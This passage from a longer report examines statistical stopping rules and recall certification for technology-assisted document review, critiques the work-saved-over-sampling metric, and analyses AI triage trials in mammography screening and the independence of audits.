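*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, by David Lewis, Eugene Yang and Ophir Frieder, demonstrates the bias with a simple case. Suppose the target recall is 50% and the sample contains ten relevant documents, so the team stops when it finds the fifth. Ten random points divide a line into 11 gaps of equal average length. If the line represents all the relevant documents in the order the team finds them, the fifth sampled document lies on average 5/11 of the way along, so average recall is 45%, although the estimate is 50%. About 62% of reviews fall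 short of 50%. A sample with 100 relevant documents would raise average recall to 49.5%.

The repeated elusion tests described earlier have the same problem, and it can also affect AutoStop, the method Li and Kanoulas propose. AutoStop selects documents at random but gives those near the top of the ranking a higher chance, so reviewers can find relevant documents and estimate the total from the same reading. The estimate has no systematic error in any given round, but the review ends the first time estimated recall passes the target, which favours rounds in which estimated recall is too high.

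### Choosing the stopping point in advance

Lewis, Yang and Frieder avoid sequential bias by deciding before the review how many relevant documents from a random sample it must find to stop. The review team draws random documents until it has a chosen number of relevant ones, *r*, and hides them from the model. It then reviews the collection in any order and stops when it has found *j* of these *r* documents. It chooses *j* so that stopping there gives at least 80% recall with 95% confidence.

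The simplest rule is to stop only after the review has found all *r* sampled relevant documents. If all the relevant documents are lined up in the order the review would find them, each sampled document has an 80% chance of being in the first 80% of the line. The review can stop short of 80% recall only if all *r* sampled documents are in that part, which has probability 0.8ʳ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. It is 0.055 with 13 documents and 0.044 with 14, so 14 is the smallest sample that can certify 80% recall.

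The team can still watch its progress because the calculation already covers its only possible stopping point. The same reasoning works for larger samples in which a few documents may remain unfound. The chance of stopping too early is the binomial probability that at least *j* of the *r* documents are in the first 80% of the line. Every stopping rule in the next table guarantees at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. The last column is *j*/(*r* + 1), by the same argument about equal gaps.

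| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop on finding | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | the 14th | 93% |
| 22 | the 21st | 91% |
| 30 | the 28th | 90% |
| 158 | the 135th | 85% |
| 457 | the 380th | 83% |

A sample of 21 is worse than one of 14 because the team still has to find every document in it. The team can miss one document only when the sample reaches 22, and two only when it reaches 30.

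A higher recall target needs a larger sample. For 95% recall, the minimum given earlier is 59 relevant documents, and at 1% prevalence a team would have to read about 5,900 random documents to find them. A class with only 30 critical cases is too small to provide that sample.

### Why a larger sample can cost less

With the smallest sample, reviewers have to continue until they find the last sampled document, which may be very far down the list. A larger sample takes more work at the start but lets them stop closer to the 80% recall they need. This can avoid a lot of reading because relevant documents become sparser towards the bottom, so each extra percentage point of recall takes longer to reach.

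Lewis, Yang and Frieder tested this on about 160,000 news articles and nine topics, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the worst review with a sample of 14 documents took 14 times as much work as the worst with 30. On a common but difficult topic, the worst review with 14 took as much work as reading 152,324 articles, nearly the whole collection. Of the sample sizes they compared in detail for that topic, 129 required the least work in the worst case.

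The smallest sample required the least total reviewing for one topic, articles about Algeria. These made up only 0.24% of the collection, so sampling had to go through about 410 irrelevant articles for each relevant one. They were also easy to rank, and the review found all of them within 6,400 articles, so it could never continue far past the point where it should have stopped.

In a lawsuit, extra recall can be undesirable even when it is free. Lewis, Yang and Frieder note that a party that must hand over 80% of the relevant documents to its opponent does not want to hand over 90%. Fletcher and Stevenson object that rules that certify recall do not account for the cost of certifying it. A larger sample reduces that cost, but the team still has to choose a sample size without knowing how hard the topic will be.

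### Testing whether the target has been missed

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen sample at the end of the review instead of the beginning. They assume that recall is below the target and stop the review when the evidence makes this implausible. The numbers below come from one of their test datasets, a review with 5,999 records.

1. The team sets a recall target and a confidence level, here 95% for both.
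2. It reads records in ranked order for a while. In this example, it has found 45 relevant records, and 5,029 remain unread.
3. It calculates the smallest number of relevant records that could be unread if recall were below 95%. Since 45 is less than 95% of 48, the answer is three.
4. It starts reading the unread records in random order.
5. It calculates the probability of finding as few relevant records as it did if three had been there when the random reading began.
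6. If that probability is below 5%, it stops. Otherwise it continues and recalculates, counting any newly found records towards recall.

In general, if the team had found *a* relevant records before the random reading and has found *k* since, the number in step 3 is

*K* = (*a* + *k*) / target recall − *a* + 1, rounded down

The probability in step 5 comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. In the example, if the team found no more relevant records, it would have to read about 3,200 records before it could stop. If the pool held three relevant records, a random 63% of the pool would miss all of them only 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the team found one more relevant record, *K* would rise to four and the required number of records would rise to about 3,800.

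The work required depends heavily on the number of relevant records. Another dataset had 240 relevant records, and 3,369 records were still unread when the team reached 95% recall. To confirm that recall, the team would have had to rule out the possibility that 13 or more of the unread records were relevant. A random sample of about 700 of them with no relevant records would have been enough.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 completed reviews, with 100 simulations of each. It missed the 95% target in 3.29% of cases and saved 15% of the screening on average. The failure rate was below the permitted 5% partly because random reading sometimes began after the review had reached the target. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the screening but missed the target in 39% of cases.

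They also tested a version without any random reading, which applies the same test to the most recent stretches of the ranked list as if they were random samples. This assumes that records the model ranked highly are at least as likely to be relevant as those it ranked lower, so a stretch with few relevant records should be at least as strong evidence as a random sample that few remain. This version missed the target in 0.95% of cases and saved 17%. The assumption can fail if the model gets stuck and leaves a cluster of relevant records further down the list.

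Both versions repeat the test as reading continues, so they are subject to sequential bias. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge they have no formal correction for this. They consider the problem small in practice because, in their simulations, reviews that were still below the target when random reading began stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended.

### Fifteen methods on 81 datasets

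Repke and colleagues published the broadest comparison in January 2026. They simulated 223 screenings of 81 datasets, mostly from systematic reviews and averaging 3,600 records each, and applied 15 stopping methods with a range of settings. Each simulation began with 500 random records and then switched to ranked order. The table shows some of the results, with a 95% target for the methods that accept one. In about a tenth of the runs, recall was at or below the figure in the last column.

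| Method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Recall in a poor run (10th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test on the ranked list | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Stopping point fixed from a sample | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of model scores, with interval | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential curve fitted to the finds | 23% | 84% | 23% |
| Total estimated from the first 500 records | 51% | 89% | 70% |
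| Point process | 60% | 53% | 2% |
| Sum of model scores, no interval | 91% | 24% | 0% |
| Knee method | no target | 90% | 36% |
| Fixed run of irrelevant records | no target | 34% | 0% |

The percentages are rounded, so a method with 100% recall may still have lost a record. Only the hypergeometric test met every tested target, from 80% to 99%, in every run. The cautious version of the score method missed an 80% target in 3% of runs, and across all its settings it lost up to half of the relevant records in about 4% of cases. The fixed stopping point missed an 80% target in 1% of runs, well within the risk such a rule allows.

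The safe methods led to a lot of unnecessary reading. In 54% of cases across all targets and settings, reviewers using the hypergeometric test read more than half of the records that a perfect rule would have left unread. Lowering the confidence level reduced this excess by 23% on average without causing failures. With the cautious score method, reviewers read almost everything in about 40% of cases. The fixed stopping point also needs a sample of relevant records. For an 80% target, collecting that sample would have meant reading 300 random records on average and up to 1,800, which Repke and colleagues did not count.

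The excess can be much greater in larger collections. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* applied the ranked version of the hypergeometric test to 45 topics in about 160,000 news articles. With a 90% recall target, reviews stopped by this test cost on average 17 times as much as the cheapest possible review, compared with 2.4 times for the knee method.

The results may understate how well the unsafe methods work. Even in the largest dataset, the 500 random records should include about 4% of the relevant ones, so a recall of 0% or 2% suggests that the method stopped the review during the random phase, when long runs of irrelevant records are normal. A sensible team would ignore the stopping rule until the ranking had begun. The figures for irrelevant runs are also averages over many run lengths, some probably shorter than a careful team would choose.

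Results also depend on how a method is implemented. S-CAL, which estimates the total number of relevant documents by sampling more thinly further down the ranking, missed its target in every run of the comparison, with an average recall of 26%. When Fletcher and Stevenson tested S-CAL with other software on reviews of diagnostic tests, it reached 98% recall and left more than half of the documents unread. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which methods can fail badly than of how often a well-built version would.

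The hypergeometric test did not fail on any of the 81 datasets, but even if they were a random sample of all reviews, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.6%. Repke and colleagues generally excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 records or less than 1% relevant, so the result provides little evidence about how the test performs when relevant items are very rare. They disclose that one of them, Finn Müller-Hansen, co-invented the test. Their code and simulation data are public, so others can check the result.

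### What published reviews report

Few reviews report enough for a reader to judge whether screening stopped safely. In the audit by Scotti and colleagues described earlier, 57 of the 96 reviews in which software excluded records gave no stopping criterion. The criterion was missing from about 70% of the Cochrane reviews and 35% of those from the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy. All the reviews in the journal *Environmental Evidence* gave one. Only seven of the 96 discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records automatically.

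The figure of 57 probably overstates how many teams stopped reading a ranked list without giving a reason. Many Cochrane reviews used a ready-made classifier that recognises randomised trials and discards everything below a set score. These teams still had a cut-off to report but did not have to decide when to stop.

Scotti and colleagues classified the stopping criteria in 38 of the other reviews. Twenty used an estimate of recall, nearly all of them with a statistical method. Thirteen used heuristics, four stopped when they were finding almost no new relevant records, and one stopped because of the time spent. Nine of the 13 heuristics were fixed cut-offs on the model's predicted probability of relevance, ranging from 0.1% to 70%. None of the nine teams gave evidence for its choice. A 70% cut-off discards records with predicted probabilities between 50% and 70%, which by the model's estimate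 are more likely than not to be relevant.

*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* explains that most ready-to-use screening tools have no stopping criterion because researchers have not agreed on one. Repke and colleagues name several major platforms that rank records, but only NACSOS, which Repke helps to develop, calculates a statistical stopping criterion. Some popular platforms do not give users the information needed to calculate one elsewhere.

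## Workload saved: what such figures show about missed cases

Developers of screening software usually advertise how much reading it saves. How much people can leave unread depends on how many relevant items they are willing to miss, so a workload figure means little without the corresponding recall. Most published figures come from replaying old reviews in which people had already labelled every record. Mammography researchers have also tested filters in live screening, and one large trial followed the women for two years to see which cancers had been missed.

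### Work saved over sampling

The usual measure in research on systematic reviews is work saved over sampling (WSS), which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2006. It compares reading in ranked order with reading in random order. Suppose a collection has 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and reviewers who follow a model's ranking have found 95 of the 100 after reading 4,000. They have left 60% of the records unread. In random order, they would have had to read about 95% of the records to find 95% of the relevant ones, which leaves 5% unread. The ranking therefore gets credit for the difference:

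WSS at 95% recall = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

*Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) gives the general formula for *N* records and a recall of *r*:

WSS = (unread irrelevant records + unread relevant records) / *N* − (1 − *r*)

The five missed records count as saved work here, along with the 5,995 irrelevant ones. This does not distort comparisons at a fixed recall, because every ranking of the same collection then misses the same number of relevant records.

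Comparisons between collections are less fair. Reviewers have to read relevant records even when the ranking is perfect, so the highest possible WSS at 95% recall is 0.95 × (1 − prevalence). *Automation of Citation Screening* puts the maximum at 0.9 when 5% of the records are relevant and 0.45 when half are. (The formula gives 0.475 for the second.) In the 15 drug reviews that researchers have used as a benchmark since Cohen's work, the share of included records ranges from 0.5% to 21.7%, according to *Rayyan*, a paper on a screening tool of that name. A WSS of 74% would be the maximum for the review with the highest share but about 20 points below the maximum for the one with the lowest.

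The next table shows two collections with the same WSS.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Relevant records | 100 | 2,000 |
| Records read to reach 95% recall | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Records a perfect ranking would need | 95 | 1,900 |
| WSS at 95% recall | 55% | 55% |
| Irrelevant records left unread | 61% | 74% |

Collection B has the better ranking, as the last row shows. That row gives the true negative rate, the share of irrelevant records that reviewers never have to read. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that rescaling WSS to remove the effect of prevalence gives exactly this rate, as Kusa, Lipani and colleagues showed in 2023. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) adds that the rate avoids some of the problems with averaging WSS over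 several datasets.

Some published WSS figures do not follow the definition. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) reports WSS of 67% to 92% at 95% recall for the screening tool ASReview, and concludes that users would find 95% of the eligible studies after screening 8% to 33% of the records. If the WSS figures were correct, the range would be 3% to 28%, because WSS at 95% recall is the share of records left unread minus five percentage points. *Research Screener* reports WSS of up to 96% for another tool at the same recall, which is above the maximum possible value of 95%. Both papers seem to have reported the share of records left unread instead.

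Summaries can add further errors. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* reports that four studies measured WSS and found six- to tenfold improvements in workload. But it also reports that two of the four found improvements of 36% to 37% and 6% to 30%, and saving 37% of the work makes a team only about 1.6 times as fast.

### Savings measured with hindsight

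A more basic objection applies even when the arithmetic is right. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, argue that researchers should claim workload savings only if their study includes a method for deciding when to stop. In the example above, a team achieves the 55% only if it stops after record 4,000. The researchers who calculated that figure could find the stopping point because they had all 10,000 labels, but a team screening new records does not have them.

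This part of the argument follows from the definition of WSS. If savings were similar from one review to the next, a team might not need to know the exact stopping point, because it could read a typical share of the list and add a margin. But Callaghan and colleagues argue that results on one dataset cannot guarantee similar results on another.

*Research Screener* tested its tool on eight completed reviews and measured how much of the list people would have had to read to find every included study. The average was 12.8%, but the share was 5% for a review of back pain and 35% for a review of sedentary behaviour and excess weight. A team that read only 12.8% of the list would have missed studies in the sedentary behaviour review. Reading 35% would have been enough in all eight, but a ninth review drawn from the same population would have about a one in nine chance of needing more. Kempny and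 colleagues' simulations, described earlier, included a review that needed 77% on average.

The argument also holds only if safe stopping requires enough extra reading to matter. The hypergeometric test from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much it requires. Suppose the team in the example happens to switch to random reading after record 4,000, with 95% as both its recall target and its confidence level. If the five remaining relevant records turn up at even intervals, the team can stop after about 3,900 more records, when it has found three of the five. It will have read about 7,900 records and left 21% unread, compared with 60% at the point chosen with hindsight. The extra reading raises its recall to 98%, but the saving is about a third of the one a paper would report.

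Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row can be worse for both recall and workload saved. Callaghan and colleagues point out that in the worst 5% of the simulations described earlier, this rule gave recall of 53% or lower, yet its most common saving was zero.

Three of the 12 authors developed stopping methods covered in the previous section, so the recommendation favours research like theirs. This does not weaken the point about hindsight, but their rule is too broad if it covers every kind of workload claim. As they acknowledge, ranking can save work without anyone stopping early. If two people each screen all 10,000 records, they do 20,000 readings. If the second person reads only the top 4,000, the total falls to 14,000, a saving of 30%, and someone still reads every record. However, a single screener may overlook some of the five relevant records further down, and no stopping rule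 addresses that risk.

### Comparing one ranking with another

WSS is more useful for comparing rankings. If researchers test two models on the same labelled records, the same hindsight raises both scores, and the model with the higher WSS has put the relevant records nearer the top. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses WSS this way and treats stopping as a separate question. At 95% recall, the average WSS was 74.3% for a method called AutoTAR, 63% for the paper's own method, and 45.5% for the AutoStop method mentioned earlier.

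The method with the highest WSS does not always save the most work in a live review. The paper's own method chooses about 20% of its documents at random, which lowers its WSS but helps it estimate how many relevant documents remain. AutoTAR chooses none for this purpose, so a team that uses it needs another way to estimate that number before it can stop safely.

Small differences in WSS may also be noise. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) reran the same command seven times on one of the benchmark drug reviews, and WSS on a single test portion varied by up to 14 points. With a second type of model, changing only the random starting values changed WSS by up to 26 points. WSS is this sensitive because it depends on the rank of one record. In a test portion with 20 relevant records, 95% recall is reached at the 19th, so WSS drops if that record moves down the list.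 Averages over many datasets are steadier.

### What later diagnoses add

Simulations on old data also treat the original reviewers' decisions as correct, a limitation that better stopping rules would not remove. If those reviewers overlooked a relevant record, the simulation counts it as irrelevant, so leaving it unread counts as work saved.

Medical screening offers a partial remedy, because some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which are evidence independent of the original reading. But many interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland and found signs of cancer in 31% of the images and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. Most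 interval cancers are therefore not evidence that a reader or filter made a mistake. In addition, slow-growing cancers that a reader or filter did overlook may not appear before follow-up ends.

The length of follow-up affects measured recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in Britain's National Health Service for 39 months after 115,973 mammograms, slightly longer than the three years between invitations. Of the cancers found by then, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had caught 43.7%, and Google's AI system would have flagged 54.1%. Both figures are lower than the 70% to 80% that programmes often report, partly because they describe one reader rather than a whole programme and partly because more of the missed cancers had time to appear.

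Later diagnoses can also reveal the limits of an apparent improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test using only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at identifying those that radiologists had missed.

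### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The strongest evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The table combines the trial's results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

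| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

MASAI was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial narrowly met its goal. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

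The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but both figures may be too high because they were calculated from known cancers only. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some women in the standard group had cancers that were missed at screening and caused no symptoms within two years. If both groups had cancer at the AI group's rate, standard reading found about 63% of the cancers in its group, rather than the reported 73.8%. The reported 80.5% for AI-supported reading would also be too high if some cancers in that group were also still undetected.

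Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. The trial cannot show how many were of either kind. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three published analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

MASAI cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, close to the 50% that dropping every second reading would have saved. A radiologist still looked at every scan, including those with the lowest scores. The trial therefore supports replacing two readers with one for low-risk scans when the AI also helps that reader, but it provides no direct evidence about leaving those scans unread.

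### Córdoba: leaving low-risk scans to the AI

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, did test exclusion. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. Each of the 31,301 women had her scan assessed under two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the system scored it from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist seeing them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

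| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Callback rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut reading by 63.6% and found 15% more cancers. It also called back about 220 more women. The share of callbacks that led to a cancer diagnosis stayed at about 13%.

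Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the trial's callback rate was noninferior, while OncoDaily reports that it was not. OncoDaily gives the margin as a relative difference of 5%, which would allow a rise from 4.8% to about 5.0%. The rate rose by nearly 15%, so it must have failed a test with that margin. Cancer detection passed its noninferiority test and was also significantly higher than under the standard strategy.

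The AI strategy found more cancers overall but missed some that the standard strategy found. Of the 252 cancers that at least one strategy found, the AI strategy alone found 54 and the standard strategy alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the AI had classed as low risk. The other 13 were in scans that radiologists read with the AI's help without calling the woman back.

Because radiologists also read all 19,917 low-risk scans under the standard strategy, the trial worked like an elusion test on the entire excluded pool. Eleven cancers in that pool give an elusion rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. The filter passed at most 241 of the 252 known cancers to radiologists, a recall of at most 95.6%. Eleven misses is a small count, so the same filter could plausibly have missed between 6 and 20 cancers in another group of this size.

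The extra cancers must have been found through the AI's help with the 11,384 scans that people read, because leaving scans unread cannot by itself find more. A clinic could therefore keep that help and still have two people read each low-risk scan. This would have found up to 239 cancers, 11 more than the trial's AI strategy, for 39,834 more readings. That is about 3,600 readings for each additional cancer, compared with 316 per cancer under the standard strategy. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably decide that their time is better used elsewhere, but it should weigh the 11 losses, which the net gain of 30 does not show.

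The 11 also include only the low-risk cancers that human readers noticed. Of the 228 cancers that the AI strategy found, the standard readers had missed 54, or 24%. If they missed the same share of visible cancers in the low-risk pool, that pool contained about 14. The true number could be higher, since most of the 11 were subtle and readers could easily have missed others like them.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image. That is about 1 per 1,000 excluded scans, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary digital mammography. The AI may have been worse at reading tomosynthesis, or the radiologists may have been better at it and so noticed more of what the AI had missed.

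Interval cancers could not be used to compare the two strategies, because the trial had no separate groups. If either strategy found a woman's cancer, doctors treated it, so nobody could observe whether it would have appeared later under the other strategy. Cancers that both strategies missed might later cause symptoms, but they would count equally against both.

The extra detections also do not necessarily mean that fewer dangerous cancers were missed. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but only 10% more invasive cancers. Finding more early disease can save lives or increase overdiagnosis, and the trial did not follow the women long enough to tell which.

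### Second readings in France

The French programme requires a second reading only when the first radiologist finds nothing suspicious. Tourasse and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI could reduce these second readings. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that they applied a model to 55,589 past mammograms from 42,419 women. The model classed 76.6% of the mammograms as low risk, and the team concluded that skipping second readings for this group could cut second-reading work by about 77%. Every mammogram would still have been read once, so total readings would have fallen by about 38%.

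An additional 183 callbacks led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the callbacks to the AI, but it is unclear why the AI would call back a woman it had classed as low risk. The numbers make more sense if human second readers made the callbacks. In that case, skipping the second reading of low-risk scans would have missed one of the 12 cancers (8%) that second readers found.

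Twelve cancers are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for that 8% runs from below 1% to 38%, so the filter could be losing almost nothing or more than a third of what second readers contribute. According to the study's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, the study was exploratory and the team did not calculate how many women it needed. The team chose scans from 2015 to 2019 so it could collect two years of follow-up data, according to MedPath, another copy of the registry. Any interval cancers in the low-risk group that a second reader could have seen but did not would be misses on top of the one in 12.

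A prospective French trial listed on MedPath compares ordinary and AI-assisted second readings, with a planned enrollment of 5,000 women. At the rate in the earlier study, second readers would find about one additional cancer among them. The trial can therefore measure time and cost, but it is far too small to show whether the AI misses cancers.

### How large a trial of exclusion would have to be

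A randomised trial of exclusion would combine MASAI's follow-up with Córdoba's unread scans. The main obstacle is the number of women it would need. In Córdoba, the filter lost 11 cancers among 31,301 women, or 0.35 per 1,000. If all of these later appeared as interval cancers in a programme like Sweden's, the interval cancer rate would rise from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000, an increase of 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need about 490,000 women, more than four times as many as MASAI. It would need even more if some of the lost cancers took longer than two years to appear.

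In such a trial, the AI would also have to help radiologists equally in both groups. Otherwise, the interval cancer rate could stay the same even if the filter excluded cancers that a person would have found, because radiologists using the AI could find enough other cancers to make up for them.

The simulations on old data are much larger, but they can count only the cancers that someone eventually found. In Hovda and colleagues' million examinations, the unread 70% contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a similar Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which cutting human reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the 11 missed cancers were 5.6% of the 198 that standard reading found. These figures come from different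 systems, cut-offs and types of image, so a programme cannot assume that its own losses will match any of them.

A more sensitive test could reveal misses without years of waiting. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial that offered MRI scans to women with negative mammograms whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Among those who had the MRI, the rate of what the trial calls "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high. MRI can show cancers that both radiologists and AI systems miss on a mammogram. But this trial used it on the women with the highest predicted risk, and a routing filter's misses are among those with the lowest. Checking the excluded pool this way would require MRI scans of a random sample of low-risk women. At Córdoba's elusion rate, 5,000 such scans would find about three cancers that radiologists can see on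 a mammogram, plus any that only an MRI can show.

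## Independence: four assumptions behind a recall figure

People who ask for an "independent" audit of a filter may mean any of four conditions, and an audit can meet one but fail the others. The first is that the audit doesn't share the filter's blind spots, because if it did, measured recall would be high however much both had missed. An MRI scan is a useful check on a mammography filter because it can show cancers that neither the filter nor a radiologist can see on a mammogram. The second condition is that the audit labels played no part in building or choosing the filter. The third is that the auditor's judgement doesn't depend on the filter's output. The fourth, which applies if the recall figure will be used for future items, is that those items resemble the audited ones.

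### Keeping audit labels out of the design

Suppose a filter excludes 80,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant. Auditors read a random 300 of the excluded documents and find eight relevant ones, about as many as expected. The team notices unfamiliar project names in the eight and adds them as search terms. The new terms catch all eight documents and 42 others like them.

The team then tests the improved filter on the same sample. The filter still excludes 292 of the 300 documents, and none of the 292 is relevant, so the usual formula gives an upper limit of about 820 misses at 95% confidence. The filter actually misses 1,950. A fresh sample of 300 would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of containing none of them. The formula assumes that the 292 documents are a random draw from those the filter excludes, but the team had changed the filter to catch the misses in this sample.

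Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the term "design-certification separation" for the requirement that the team fix both the filter and the audit procedure before anyone looks at the audit labels. Even if the team learns only that a filter failed its audit, it gains some information about where the misses are, so a filter redesigned in response needs new audit labels. Auditors may still use the labels they have seen to choose the next item or decide when to stop, provided they follow a procedure chosen in advance and proved valid for that use.

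Old audit labels, including the misses, are good training material for the next version, but that version then needs a fresh sample. Relativity's basic elusion test meets this condition automatically, since it draws only from documents that nobody has coded. Its whole-collection version can draw documents that helped train the model and reuse their codes, so a reviewer's mistake can distort both the model and the measurement of its recall. Cormack and colleagues object to this circularity in litigation generally, where the same review decisions are often used to train a system, decide when to stop and validate the result.

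Even with fresh labels, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A team that wants to allow itself two rounds can give each a 2.5% chance of error. To show an elusion rate of at most 1%, each round then needs 368 items with no misses instead of 299. Confidence sequences, described earlier, are another option, but the team has to choose its method before the first round. Under the *Broiler Chicken* order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, parties repeat validation "as warranted" if the samples show that many important documents remain. The order doesn't adjust for the number of attempts, but it isn't meant to provide a certificate either. Estimated recall is one consideration alongside the novelty and importance of the missed documents.

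### Hiding the filter's decision from the auditor

Forrest's ACEDS article lists one possible cause of inflated recall as being that auditors expect excluded documents to be irrelevant, but it does not measure the effect.

The largest measurement of a similar effect comes from mammography. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.12 million women in England and compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader had called back a woman attending her first screening, second readers who could see this agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who could not. When the first reader had not called the woman back, the second reader did so in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision.

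An elusion test is more like the second situation, so this is evidence against a large bias. But first readers pass about 95% of scans, so a second reader who cannot see the decision will expect a pass anyway. The comparison was also not randomised, and first readers called back fewer women when the second reader was blinded, a difference that blinding cannot have caused. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study that points the other way, in which screening found 83% of cancers when second readers were blinded and 76% when they were not.

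The usual remedy is to mix excluded items with others and hide where each came from, as the *Broiler Chicken* order requires. But the order lets a party choose an expert who took part in the original review. That expert will not see the earlier codes but may still have the same mistaken idea of relevance.

Mixing also helps because people overlook targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people answered "absent" more readily, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals were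 not reliably less affected than novices.

These experiments may overstate the effect in an audit. The effect was stronger when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which auditors seldom do. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The experiments may also understate the effect, because most put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and relevant documents often make up a smaller share of an elusion sample. In Forrest's example, relevant documents made up 2% of the unreviewed sample but 23% of the mixed sample of 3,000.

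Another way to make relevant items less rare is to plant some. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Airports already plant images of weapons in X-rayed luggage to train and monitor staff.

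If the same is true of documents, which these experiments did not test, planted documents will help auditors recognise similar ones but do little to help them recognise unusual ones. This is another reason to doubt planted documents as a measure of the share of relevant items that auditors recognise.

An auditor who sees the filter's score or reasoning may also defer to it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system described to them as 96% accurate. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

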